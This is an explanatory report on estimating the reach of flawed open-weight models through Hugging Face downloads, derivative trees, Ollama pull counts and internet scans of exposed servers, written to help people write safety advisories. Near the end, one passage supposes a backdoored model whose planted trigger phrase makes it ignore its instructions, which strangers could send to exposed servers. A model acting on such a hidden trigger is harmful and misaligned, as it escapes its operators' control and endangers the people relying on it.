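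This makes it hard to decide which of several flawed models to deal with first. Researchers might find equally serious flaws in Qwen3-0.6B and DeepSeek-R1 in the same week. Qwen3-0.6B has 4.4 times as many downloads. If the same share of each model's deployments fetches from the Hub, Qwen3-0.6B has more deployments only if its r is less than 4.4 times that of DeepSeek-R1. Its r could easily be higher than that, because the model is so convenient for testing. Dividing its download count by Lambert and Brand's factor of 10 to 50 wouldn't solve this, since that factor also reflects real use by people who run small models because they are cheap.

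Counting users may change the ranking further. DeepSeek-R1 needs expensive servers, and whoever pays for them usually has many users. Lambert and Brand's traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosted models, also suggest that DeepSeek's influence is larger than its downloads imply. A ranking by downloads can therefore place large models too low, because it undercounts their deployments and ignores how many people each deployment serves.

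Lambert and Brand's answer to the size problem is to compare each model only with others of similar size at the same age. Their Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, is

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t).

Here D(m, t) is the number of downloads model m has t days after its release. (In the earlier formulas, D was the number of deployments.) The denominator C₁₀(b, t) is the tenth-highest download count at that age among leading models in the same size class, b. Lambert and Brand use tenth place rather than the average because a single hit can raise the average about tenfold. They calculate scores at seven ages, from 7 to 365 days. A score above 1 means that the model has more downloads than the tenth-placed model had at the same age.

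DeepSeek OCR, a model with 3 billion parameters that reads text in images, had 302,000 downloads after seven days. The cutoff for its class was about 24,000, so its score was 302,000 / 24,000 ≈ 12.6. (Lambert and Brand give 12.68, since the exact cutoff is slightly lower.) The most popular model in its class had far more downloads, at 206.8 million, but the score showed within a week that DeepSeek OCR was spreading unusually fast. After 180 days it had 21.4 million downloads. Knowing this early is useful when a flaw is discovered soon after release, because a quick warning could reach early adopters before most other users download the model.

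Early scores can also be misleading. MiniMax M2.1, a model with 229 billion parameters, scored 4.16 after a week but 0.78 after 90 days. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of reference. In January 2026, Lambert still divided by the median of the ten most-downloaded models in the class, which gave DeepSeek OCR a score of 30 for practically the same number of downloads.

RAM does not measure reach, and ranking flawed models by it would have its own faults. After 30 days, DeepSeek OCR had 4.3 million downloads and a score of 8.59, while GLM-5, a very large model from Z.AI, had 4.4 million and a score of 20.21. GLM-5 scored higher because so many downloads are rare for a very large model. The higher score may hint that more of GLM-5's downloads led to serious use, but it doesn't mean that GLM-5 had more than twice as many deployments. RAM works best within a size class, where r is likely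 to be similar across models. To compare models from different classes, an author needs other evidence, such as the products known to use them.

### What remains after cleaning

In the formula D = C / (f × r), all of this cleaning affects r. Removing repeats and robots brings the count closer to the number of parties that fetched a model. The cleaning leaves f, the share of deployments that fetch from the Hub, as uncertain as before. No filter can count a copy that a company got from ModelScope, Ollama's registry or a colleague's hard drive, because the Hub has no record of it.

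Cleaning can narrow the estimate from the earlier example of a million raw downloads, where f between 0.04 and 1 and r between 5 and 500 gave 2,000 to 5,000,000 deployments. Suppose the daily rule reduces the million downloads to 50,000 user-days, in line with the average for the whole Hub, and a typical requester appears on 2 to 10 days. There would then be 5,000 to 25,000 requesters. If each stands for one deployment and f still lies between 0.04 and 1, the estimate is 5,000 to 625,000 deployments. The highest estimate is now 125 times the lowest, down from 2,500 times, and the uncertainty in f accounts for a factor of 25 in that ratio.

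Counting each requester as one deployment is generous, because the log also doesn't record what happens after the download. A student who tries a model for ten minutes and a clinic that installs it for three years may leave identical entries. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the Hub, such as a scan, a customer list or a product's documentation.

The deduplicated data that Longpre and colleagues released end in August 2025, and their live dashboard uses the less precise public counts. For a flaw in a newer model, an advisory writer would have to ask Hugging Face to repeat the calculation or, if the publisher pays for the request log, ask the publisher. The request should cover the model's whole life, without a one-year limit, and should include the number of users who fetched the model on only one day, because they either gave up on it or kept a copy.

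## Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the counting of copies

Hugging Face counts downloads separately for each repository, so when a model is uploaded again to a new repository, its count restarts from zero. This happened in 2024 to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway created in 2022 with funding from Stability AI. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the model's training data included illegal images of child abuse.

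Runway deleted the model's repository on August 29, 2024. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still publicly available. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway's explanation, a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". The quoted words don't mention the training data. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), Hugging Face said only that it had not removed the model.

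The same article cites Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, who found that people and programs had downloaded the model from Hugging Face over 6 million times in the past month, more than any other image generator on the site. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,790,115 recent downloads for the same repository as of July 2024. The two counts are less than two months apart, and neither source explains the increase.

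After August 29, that address no longer had a download counter. Anyone who tracked the model only there would have concluded that its 6 million monthly downloads had stopped.

### The model's new addresses

Other accounts already held copies. The file history in Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* (2024) shows that one user duplicated someone else's copy on the day of the deletion.

The main copy belongs to an account named "SD v1.5 community", which has one member. An early Hugging Face listing showed 3.77 million downloads for this copy, almost the same number that Stalnaker and colleagues had recorded for the original. A later listing showed 2.36 million. Some people may have stopped using the model, but they may also have switched to another copy or stored the files privately. The number of likes rose from 515 to 886 over the same period, but likes mostly accumulate, so the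 rise doesn't show whether use fell.

One user found the copy by asking a support question. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, got an error at the old address and mistook it for a problem with the model's license. A reply explained that the repository no longer existed and recommended the community copy, which had "the same content". The deletion did not serve as a warning to this user, who learned only where else to get the model.

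The copies soon ranked among the most popular models on the site. In Longpre and colleagues' list of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, a repository named stable-diffusion-v1-5 is second, with 2.4% of downloads, and stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive is fifth, with 1.1%. Together, these copies of a 2022 model account for 3.5% of downloads, more than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which is first on the list.

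Stable Diffusion 1.5 appears in the study's filtered count only because Runway deleted the original and the re-upload got a new creation date. If the original had stayed online, the one-year filter would have excluded it as too old.

Other copies are harder to find. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes a copy whose notice misspells Runway's account name as "ruwnayml", so an exact search for the old address would miss it. The sample code on that page loads the model from another address, sd-legacy/stable-diffusion-v1-5, so anyone who uses the code adds to the download count there. Hugging Face's *sd1.5backup* is a single compressed file of 15.2 GB with no description. The Hub probably doesn't count downloads of it, because the Hub counts requests for certain settings files and this repository has none of them.

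Some copies are not on Hugging Face. IEEE Spectrum found the model still available on Civitai, another site for sharing image models, along with hundreds of derivatives. People who already had the files could also keep using them. In a post for users of the diffusers library, Dhruv Nair explained that programs would still work on computers that had Runway's repository in their cache.

An estimate of reach therefore has to begin with a list of addresses, which the publisher of a flawed model should compile before deleting anything. File hashes can help, because identical weight files have the same hash even if their names differ. But they can't identify a compressed archive or a quantized version, because its bytes are different.

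### Adding up a family tree

Derivatives are harder to count than exact copies. Most popular models have them, and a download of a derivative can count toward the derivative itself or toward the model it came from. Longpre and colleagues call the second method Recursive Model Attribution. They use it to chart how the shares of developers and countries changed over time, because it credits a company for models that other people built on its work.

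Their definition of a derivative requires inherited weights, not just the same architecture or code. This suits a safety estimate well, because a flaw in the weights can pass to models that inherit them.

Let d(m) be the downloads of model m's own repository. The recursive total R(m) is

R(m) = d(m) + the sum of R(c) over all models c made directly from m.

Take a small family in which, to keep things simple, each download stands for one deployment that fetched that repository.

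| Model | Made from | Own downloads, d | Recursive total, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the base model | – | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Q, a quantized version | B | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| A, an adapter | B | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| F, a fine-tune | B | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| G, a quantized version of the fine-tune | F | 40,000 | 40,000 |

F's total is 30,000 + 40,000 = 70,000. B's total is 100,000 + 60,000 + 20,000 + 70,000 = 250,000, two and a half times the figure on its own page. The difference can be similar for real models. Among the most-downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues examined by hand, fine-tunes accounted for 21% of downloads, models with additional pretraining for 16%, and quantized models for 4%. Counting only original base models would have missed at least this 41% of downloads.

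However, 250,000 overstates the number of deployments. The adapter A does nothing without B, so a new deployment of A normally downloads both, and the recursive total counts it twice. If all 20,000 deployments of A also downloaded B from the Hub, the family has 250,000 − 20,000 = 230,000 deployments. If half of them got B from Civitai or a colleague, only 10,000 are counted twice, and the family has 240,000. An author who doesn't know where adapter users get the base model can report the total both with and without the adapters.

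The overlap may be much larger for image models. Longpre and colleagues describe thousands of hobbyists making adapters for Stable Diffusion, and many of these adapters are for a particular artistic style. Someone who tries ten styles on one computer may download ten adapters and one base model, which makes 11 downloads for a single deployment.

Full fine-tunes can cause the same problem, even though they contain all the weights they need. Nair's post is about a function that loads a model from a single file. When a user loaded a derivative of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the function got the settings from Runway's repository. The Hub probably counted this as a download of the original. If so, some of the 6 million monthly downloads came from people running derivatives. After the deletion, Nair suggested taking the settings from a derivative called DreamShaper instead, which may have raised DreamShaper's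 count.

Merges also need care. If somebody merges F with another fine-tune of B, the formula counts the merged model's downloads twice, once through each parent. Listing every distinct descendant of B first, then adding each one's downloads once, is safer. In the July 2024 data of Stalnaker and colleagues, 5,673 models were listed with two or more parents.

The sum also has to start at the model where the flaw first appeared. If that was F, the relevant total is 70,000, and the 100,000 downloads of B don't matter. A flaw in the training data may have entered at an earlier model than the one in the headlines. According to the model card that mentions "ruwnayml", versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion both continued from version 1.2, which continued from 1.1, and all of them used subsets of the same image collection. A tree that starts at 1.5 leaves out 1.4 and everything made from it.

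### Repackaged models

The three repackaging groups that together received more than 22% of recent downloads had very different shares. Longpre and colleagues list lmstudio-community at 16.4%, comfy at 5.4% and mlx-community at 2.6%. lmstudio-community alone had more downloads than DeepSeek and Qwen combined.

Judging by their names, at least six of the ten most-downloaded new models were copies or conversions of an existing model. They include the two Stable Diffusion copies, a repackaged video generator and compressed versions of small Llama and Qwen models. So an author who looked up a flawed Llama or Qwen model on its developer's page could easily miss the version that most people had.

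Lambert and Brand treat these conversions differently. When they count derivatives, they leave out re-uploads in GGUF and MLX, two formats for running models on personal computers, because small, popular models attract so many that they would inflate the number of fine-tunes. They also require a derivative to have more than five downloads and to name a parent on their hand-picked list. Excluding the re-uploads makes sense because they want to know which models developers choose to build on, and ten people converting the same Qwen model to GGUF tells them little about that.

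An estimate of a flaw's reach should include conversions. Their weights are the same as the original's or a rounded version of them, so they are more likely to have the flaw than fine-tunes, whose further training may have weakened or removed it. Quantized versions still need testing, though. Lambert and Brand's rule counts fine-tunes but excludes conversions, so it leaves out the derivatives most likely to have the flaw.

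The concern about inflation applies more to repository counts than to download counts. Ten GGUF versions of one model are ten derivatives, but a person who needs one file usually downloads from only one of them. Adding the ten download counts is therefore reasonable, as long as the estimate accounts for the different rule the Hub uses to count GGUF files.

### Missing and misleading labels

Counting copies this way requires a record of which model came from which. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to read model cards and papers, but only for their sample of the most popular models. For the rest of the Hub, researchers depend on uploaders to name the base model in an optional label.

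Stalnaker and colleagues collected these labels for 760,460 models in July 2024. Only 117,245 models, or 15.4%, named any base model. The other 84.6% are not all unlabeled derivatives, because many models on the Hub have no parent. Thousands of those are exercises from a course or tutorial, such as the 5,660 models named ppo-LunarLander-v2. The researchers didn't establish what share of true derivatives had a label, but among 187 of the most popular models, they confirmed by hand that eight were quantized versions of other models. None of the eight named its base model in the proper field.

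A missing label can remove more than one model from the sum. In the example family, if G's uploader names no parent, B's total loses 40,000 downloads. If F's uploader names none, B loses all 70,000, even though G is correctly labeled as a version of F.

The July 2024 data contain a real case of this. One of the ten models that uploaders most often named as their base was unsloth/llama-3-8b-bnb-4bit, which, as its name suggests, is a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Uploaders named it as the parent of 2,363 models. Its own uploader named no parent for it, so a program that followed the labels down from Meta's model would have reached none of the 2,363 through it, though an advisory about Llama 3 8B would have needed to cover many of them.

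Long chains make such breaks more likely. At least half of the chains that Stalnaker and colleagues could reconstruct contained four or more models, and so three or more links. If uploaders record each link with an independent probability of 70%, the chance of tracing the fourth model in a chain back to the first is 0.7³, or about 34%.

Labels can also be ambiguous or wrong. In 16,477 cases, uploaders gave a base model's name without its owner, as in "roberta-base", a name that 40 different models shared. Stalnaker and colleagues assigned these to the most popular model with that name, which is sensible but may count some derivatives under the wrong model. Another 675 models had labels that listed them as their own parent. Such errors can raise or lower a total, though a program can easily find the self-references. Missing labels always lower the total, and a program can't catch them because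 there is no entry to check.

Deleting a repository also makes its derivatives harder to count. Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5 was labeled as the base of 2,438 models in July 2024, but its address no longer existed seven weeks later. A search for derivatives of the community copy will miss these models unless their owners have since changed the labels. Anyone writing an advisory has to search under the old address and every copy's address, then combine the results.

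It is possible to correct roughly for missing labels. Let ℓ be the share of all derivative downloads that the labels can trace to the base. Then

true derivative downloads = traced derivative downloads / ℓ.

Suppose that only Q has a label in the example family. An author can then trace only 60,000 of the 150,000 derivative downloads to B, so B's total appears to be 160,000 instead of 250,000. If the author could find out that ℓ is 0.4, dividing 60,000 by 0.4 would give the full 150,000. The 15.4% from Stalnaker and colleagues can't replace ℓ because it is a share of all models on the Hub and ignores how often people download them. Using it here would give about 390,000 derivative downloads instead of 150,000.

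One way to estimate ℓ for a particular model is to search the Hub for possible derivatives, check the few hundred most-downloaded ones by hand, and calculate what share of the confirmed derivatives' downloads the labels would have traced. Checking the most popular ones first matters because a label missing from a repository with 2 million downloads affects the estimate more than a thousand missing from abandoned experiments.

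The search should cover licenses as well as names. The Llama 3 license requires the names of derivatives to begin with "llama3", but only 473 of the 3,335 models that declared this license complied. Searching for "llama" anywhere in the name would have missed 914 of the 3,335. Searching by license as well would have found them all, but uploaders often drop the license along with the parent's name. Derivatives that have lost both are probably missing from the hand-checked sample too, which would make the estimate of ℓ too high and even the corrected total too low.

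## Ollama: pull counts and internet scans

Many people who run open models on their own machines get them through Ollama, a free program that downloads a model with one command and runs it as a server. Other software on the machine, such as a chat app or code editor, sends prompts to that server and receives the model's answers.

Two public measures indicate how much people use Ollama: the pull count displayed for each model in its library, and security companies' internet scans for Ollama servers that accept requests from anyone. Popular models have pull counts in the tens of millions, while scans suggest that only about 25,000 servers are exposed on an average day. Repeated pulls explain part of the gap, and servers that scans can't detect explain another part, but nobody knows how large either part is.

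### One pull count for several models

Around May 2026, Llama 3.1 had 114.1 million pulls, the most of any model that Ollama listed. The figure covers all three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and all 93 tags, which are labels for particular versions and levels of compression. Ollama's page for the model does not break the figure down. Most pulls are presumably of the smallest size, because it runs on a good laptop and the largest needs a very expensive server. If researchers found a flaw in only the 405-billion-parameter version, the count would not show how many pulls were of that version.

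DeepSeek-R1's 85 million pulls are harder still to interpret because they cover models built on different base models. Only the largest of the seven sizes, with 671 billion parameters, is DeepSeek's own model. DeepSeek made the other six by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on the large model's answers. These six started from the Qwen and Llama weights, so a flaw in one of those Qwen models might well survive in the version that Ollama lists as DeepSeek-R1. A flaw in DeepSeek's large model could reach the smaller ones only through the answers they were trained on. Even at 4 bits per weight, the large model takes up more than 300 GB, so it probably accounts for very few of the pulls. An advisory about the large model that quoted the 85 million would greatly overstate its reach.

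Some pulls transfer no weights. Ollama's library includes Gemini 3 Flash, whose weights Google has not released, as a "cloud" model, so users' prompts go to a hosted copy. It had 570,300 pulls. GLM-5, an open-weight model that seems to be available on Ollama only as a cloud model, had 621,500. All of those pulls may lead to a single deployment, whose operator could replace a flawed version for everyone at once.

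### Pulls without people

The counts also include a lot of traffic that doesn't look human. The table compares the May figures with those Ollama showed around September 2025.

| Model | Tags | September 2025 | May 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.2 | 63 | 34.6M | 68.5M | 33.9M |
| llama3.1 | 93 | 102.2M | 114.1M | 11.9M |
| neural-chat | 50 | 144,300 | 998,300 | 854,000 |
| sqlcoder | 48 | 128,300 | 979,600 | 851,300 |
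| samantha-mistral | 49 | 106,400 | 930,500 | 824,100 |
| llama3-gradient | 35 | 114,200 | 936,200 | 822,000 |
| reflection | 17 | 116,400 | 584,300 | 467,900 |
| llava-phi3 | 4 | 121,800 | 279,600 | 157,800 |

Two models that had attracted little interest, sqlcoder, which writes database queries, and samantha-mistral, a companion chatbot, each gained more than 800,000 pulls in eight months. It would be a strange coincidence if demand explained both increases. At least a dozen other little-used models with 33 or more tags gained between 820,000 and 854,000 pulls, while models with fewer tags generally gained less. One or more programs pulling many tags of every model in the library would produce this pattern, but Ollama hasn't explained it, so the cause remains a guess.

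Automated traffic on this scale would make up only about 7% of the increase for Llama 3.1, but it could be nearly the whole count for a rarely used derivative. MedLlama2, a model for answering medical questions, had 536,700 pulls in May 2026. This is weak evidence that many clinics had adopted it, because everythinglm and codeup, two similarly obscure old models with about as many tags, had 535,000 and 559,500. Anyone citing a pull count below a few million should first look up some forgotten models with a similar number of tags and treat their counts as the background level.

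The increases also give a different ranking from the totals. Llama 3.1 has the most pulls overall, but Llama 3.2 gained almost three times as many as Llama 3.1 during these eight months. The recent increase is a better guide than the total to who might be running a model now, but it can be calculated only if someone saved the earlier figure.

### What counts as one pull

Ollama does not appear to have published a rule for counting pulls, and its FAQ doesn't mention one. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says only that the company collects IP addresses and "model download metadata". The company could probably estimate how many different addresses pulled a model, but it displays only the total number of pulls. Outsiders don't know whether checking for an update counts as a pull, or whether an interrupted download that resumes counts twice.

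Registries for container images, which are packaged programs ready to run, are the closest comparison because Ollama fetches models much as container software fetches images. It first requests a manifest, a short list of files with their hashes, and then downloads the files. A registry that counts manifest requests will count even a computer that already has every file.

Docker, which runs the largest such registry, Docker Hub, does publish a definition of a pull. A pull includes a version check and any download that follows, and some programs only perform the check. Pulling an image that comes in versions for several types of processor counts once for each type. Counting addresses instead could undercount installations, since a hosting platform may use one address for many customers. Ollama's container image has over 100 million downloads on Docker Hub. By Docker's definition, this could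 represent far fewer installations, and it doesn't show which models people run.

LinuxServer.io, a volunteer group that packages popular programs as container images, had better data than most publishers because its pulls were recorded by Scarf, a service that also estimates the number of separate users. The group's *Unravelling Some Stats* (2021) covers a month in which about 40,000 users made 298,403 pulls. The average was 7.5 pulls per user, but the median was one. Two users made 73,000 pulls between them, almost a quarter of the total, which works out to one pull every 71 seconds for each. The next ten made another 55,000. The group blamed update programs that people had set up badly or set to check too often.

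These few machines changed the ranking as well as the total. Wireguard had the most pulls (48,667), followed by code-server (41,803). Plex had the most users (2,638), followed by wireguard (2,012), and code-server wasn't in the top five. Wireguard's users averaged 24 pulls each, while plex's averaged fewer than five, since plex wasn't in the top five by pulls. So r, the number of counted requests per deployment, differed at least fivefold between two images from the same publisher in the same month. Scarf's definition of a user suits deployment estimates quite well, because it usually counts one person's laptop and home server separately.

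A program can inflate a pull count even when nobody uses the image. In the Docker forum thread *2 Million Pulls in 12 days!*, the owner of a little-known database tool noticed that its image had been pulled over 2 million times since an update less than two weeks earlier. The count rose by almost 600,000 in the next twelve hours and eventually passed 5.3 million. The owner suspected that a bot had read the project's instructions and run the command in them. Ollama prints a ready-made command on every model's page, so bots could inflate its counts in the same way.

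### Models that bypass the library

Ollama can also fetch models from outside its own library. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Site problem for ollama pull*, a user runs a modified Qwen model by giving Ollama an address that begins with "hf.co". The files then come from Hugging Face, and Ollama's library has no page for this model, so it shows no pull count for it. Users can also build a model from files already on their disk. People are more likely to use these routes for derivatives than for famous base models, because the library holds only a couple of hundred models, most of them well known.

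The same thread shows that operators may be wrong about what they run. The repository's name referred to version 6 of the model, but the short command that Hugging Face generated downloaded version 5, because both versions had the same compression label. Someone who had used the command to get version 6 would have thought an advisory that named only version 5 was irrelevant. Advisories should therefore also give the hash of each affected file, so that operators can check their own copies.

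Other runners have their own download routes. LM Studio (2026) states in its privacy policy that it receives information when somebody searches for or downloads a model, but Ollama's count doesn't include those downloads. Adding Ollama's pulls to Hugging Face's downloads covers more of these routes, but the sum has no clear unit because only one of the two companies has published its counting rule.

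### A scan over 293 days

Internet scans look for machines that are running Ollama. A scanner sends a short request to every public internet address and records which ones respond as Ollama does. Ollama has no built-in login, so an exposed server will normally also list its installed models for anyone who asks. Hugging Face and Ollama's library do not provide this kind of evidence about a model after it is downloaded.

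The largest published scan is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of that security research group and the scanning company Censys. Over 293 days in 2025, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. (A host is a machine on the internet, which scanners usually identify by its address.) The observations were very unevenly spread:

| Times seen | Share of hosts | Approximate number | Share of observations |
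|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 36% | 63,000 | Under 1% |
| 2 to 100 | 51% | 89,000 | About 23% |
| Over 100 | 13% | 23,000 | Almost 76% |

The 23,000 hosts in the last row averaged about 240 observations each. They are probably the best candidates for deployments that someone uses regularly. SentinelLABS also identified about 5,000 hosts that were reachable 87% of the time and ran 1.8 models on average.

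Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2. SentinelLABS ranked the families by observations, which favors hosts that are always on; by unique hosts, which counts each host once, however often it was seen; and by host-days, the number of days on which each host appeared. The top three were the same in all three rankings. This suggests that short-lived and permanent servers hold a similar mix of models, and that the estimate of each family's share of exposed servers is more reliable than the estimate of the total number of servers.

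Ollama labels each model with a family, which describes its architecture and is not the same as its base model. For example, a small DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen is labeled "qwen2". If SentinelLABS relied on these labels, it counted many DeepSeek-R1 installations under Qwen2 or Llama. A smaller study by Censys supports this. Its researchers asked exposed servers to repeat their instructions, and at least 12% of the answers identified the model as DeepSeek-R1, a high share for a model missing from the top three families. Anyone using a scan for an advisory should request counts by full model name and file hash.

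Adding up hosts per model also counts many machines more than once. Llama and Qwen2 models were present together on 40,694 hosts, and the average observation found three to four models. About 2,600 hosts held 20 or more. Some of these models probably sit unused after a brief trial. Counting only models loaded at the moment of the scan would undercount those in use, because by default Ollama unloads a model five minutes after its last use. If a clinic sent its server one document an hour, most scans would find no model loaded.

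The scan is more useful for deciding which files to test. At least 72% of the compression formats SentinelLABS observed used 4 bits per weight, and one of them, Q4_K_M, was present on 48% of hosts. Someone who tested only the developer's 16-bit original would therefore learn little about the version most of these operators have.

### One machine with many addresses

The scanners found 175,108 hosts over the 293 days, but far fewer were exposed at once. The 7.23 million observations average about 24,700 a day. If the scanners recorded each host at most once a day, that is also the average number of hosts exposed each day. If they recorded some hosts more often, the average is lower. The 293-day total of hosts is therefore at least seven times the daily average.

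Many of the extra hosts may be the same machines under new addresses. Internet providers often give a home connection a new address every few days or weeks, and a rented cloud server may get one whenever its owner recreates it. Over the 293 days, a home computer whose address changed weekly would appear as 42 hosts, and one whose address changed daily could appear as 293, each seen once. SentinelLABS classified 56% of the hosts as belonging to networks that connect homes and offices, so address changes are probably common. Real turnover also adds to the total, because some people open a server for a short test or close it after noticing they exposed it by mistake. The published data can't separate address changes from real turnover.

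A longer scan therefore always gives a larger cumulative total, even if the number of machines stays the same. The daily average is better for estimating current deployments.

But even a perfect daily count would miss most installations, because by default Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. An operator has to change a setting before it accepts connections from other machines, and even then a home router or company firewall may block requests from outside. A scan can't detect the programmer's laptop from the first section, or a hospital server that only the hospital's staff can reach. It finds only the installations whose operators opened them to the internet, often by accident.

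If 1% of Ollama installations were exposed, the daily average of 24,700 exposed installations would imply a total of 2.47 million. If 0.1% were exposed, the total would be 24.7 million. No source establishes the real share, and the pull counts don't settle it either. Six popular models (llama3.2, nomic-embed-text, deepseek-r1, gemma3, qwen3 and llama3.1) gained about 140 million pulls between September 2025 and May 2026. About 25,000 exposed servers with four models each hold 100,000 copies of models, or one for every 1,400 of those pulls. Either there are very many hidden installations or most pulls are repeats, and probably both are true.

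Hidden installations may run different models from exposed ones. For example, a company that keeps its server behind a firewall may also choose larger models or update them less often.

### From 5,200 to 300,000 exposed servers

Four published figures for the number of exposed Ollama servers differ by a factor of almost 60. Marr, a security engineer at the company Intruder, reports over 5,200 in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports 10,600, the joint scan found 175,108, and Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives about 300,000.

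| Figure | Primary source | Date | Method | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,200 | Marr | 2026 | Search of web addresses with AI-related names | Servers found under those names |
| 10,600 | Censys | September 2025 | One-day snapshot, likely decoys removed | Hosts on one day |
| 175,108 | SentinelLABS | 293 days in 2025 | Repeated scans | Hosts seen at least once |
| 300,000 | Cyera | May 2026 | Not stated | "Internet-facing instances" |

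Instead of scanning the whole internet, Marr searched the public logs that record a website's name when it gets a security certificate. Searching for names such as those beginning with "ai." or "llm." produced about 2 million hosts to check. The sample could not include servers without a name, such as those on home connections, and Marr describes the result as "merely a slice" of the total. Of the 5,200 servers, 1,652 answered a harmless greeting without asking for a login. Some servers offered closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so a working Ollama server isn't necessarily running an open model.

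Censys started with 21,100 hosts in its snapshot, more than half of them in one of Amazon's networks. No host at Hetzner, the next-largest provider, offered more than 26 services, but over 70% of the Amazon hosts appeared to offer at least 49 at once. Real servers rarely run so many services, so Censys concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to observe attackers. It excluded every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600, or about half of the original total.

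A scan's count also depends on which ports it checks. A port is a numbered entry point on a machine, and Ollama uses 11434 unless its operator picks another. Censys checks all 65,535 ports and found over a quarter of the Ollama servers on ports other than 11434, which a scan limited to the default would have missed.

The unfiltered count of 21,100 is close to the daily average of 24,700 from the joint scan, which covered the same month. SentinelLABS doesn't mention removing honeypots. If it kept them, they would be especially common among the 23,000 hosts seen over 100 times, because honeypots stay online day and night. The number of real servers in regular use could then be well below 23,000. The difference between 10,600 and 175,108 thus comes mostly from the length of the scan and perhaps from honeypots, and can be explained without growth in the number of servers.

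Growth also poorly explains the difference between two other counts of exposed servers. *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) reports about 25,000 in April 2026, 22 times the 1,139 that Cisco found in September 2025 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices (*Detecting Exposed LLM Servers*). But Censys found 10,600 in September 2025, even after removing likely decoys. Compared with Censys's figures, the increase by April was between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold, and some of that may also come from differences in method.

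The 300,000 figure spread most widely. It accompanied CVE-2026-7482, the bug described earlier that could leak an Ollama server's memory. SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* attributes the figure to Cyera, the security company that discovered the bug. Cyera presents it as the number of servers currently on the public internet but doesn't explain its method in its advisory or its longer technical report. The figure is about twelve times the estimate for the previous month. Counting old records, decoys and several ports per machine might produce a number that high, but this is speculation. Until Cyera publishes a method, 300,000 is best treated as an upper estimate from one company, however many news reports repeat it.

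Cyera also writes that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default. Ollama's FAQ and SentinelLABS both contradict this. Cyera may have meant the container version, which accepts outside connections once an operator opens its port. The difference affects estimates because a scan would find a much larger share of installations if Cyera's description applied to all of them.

### A count of exposed servers fits the bug better

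The number of exposed servers is worth estimating for CVE-2026-7482, even if the estimate may be inaccurate, because an attacker had to be able to contact the server. Exposed servers were therefore in the most urgent danger, while a laptop that accepted no outside connections was safe from strangers on the internet.

Even so, not all of the servers were vulnerable, because some would have had the fix, in version 0.17.1, by the time the figure appeared. According to Cyera's timeline, Ollama shared a proposed fix on February 25, 2026, more than two months before the bug became public on May 1. Ollama's Mac and Windows versions download updates automatically and install them when the user restarts the program, while Linux users have to run the installer again. But the figure leaves out servers inside company networks, which a malicious employee or an intruder could have attacked. Counting servers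 by software version as well as by location would have been more informative.

A flaw in a model usually causes harm through ordinary use, so a laptop with no outside connections is no safer than an exposed server. Counting exposed servers to measure the reach of such a flaw misses most of the machines that have the model and includes many that don't.

Flaws that an outsider can set off are an exception. Suppose somebody has planted a hidden trigger in a model, so that a particular phrase makes it ignore its instructions. Any stranger can send that phrase to an exposed server. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model operate other software and could turn a bad answer into a harmful action. When a flaw works this way, the exposed servers with the affected model should be counted separately and their operators warned early.

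Unlike download counts, scans also provide an address to contact. A cloud company can forward a warning to the customer who rents a server, and an internet provider may be able to do the same for a home connection. However, SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. Repeated scans can also show whether an advisory is working by tracking whether the share of servers with the flawed file falls in the following weeks.

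### Estimating the servers that both scans missed

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also estimate how many exposed servers two scans both missed. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch another batch. If half the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of servers in the two scans, and m the number that appear in both. The second scan found the share m / n₁ of the servers from the first. If it found the same share of all N exposed servers, then n₂ / N = m / n₁, and therefore

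N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The first scan, by Censys, found 10,600 hosts in September 2025. The second, reported in LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), found 12,269 servers without a login in February 2026. Neither company has published a comparison of the two lists, so m has to be assumed. If 5,000 servers were on both, the second scan found 47% of the first list, and N = 10,600 × 12,269 / 5,000 ≈ 26,000. The two lists together would contain 17,869 different servers, which leaves about 8,100 that both scans missed.

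| Assumed number in both scans (m) | Estimated total (N) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 16,300 |
| 5,000 | 26,000 |
| 2,000 | 65,000 |
| 500 | 260,000 |

An author can get almost any of the published totals above 16,000 by choosing m. Using the actual overlap would remove that choice, and the result would then look very precise. With m = 5,000, the standard formula for sampling error gives a margin of only about 400 servers in either direction, but the assumptions behind that margin fail here.

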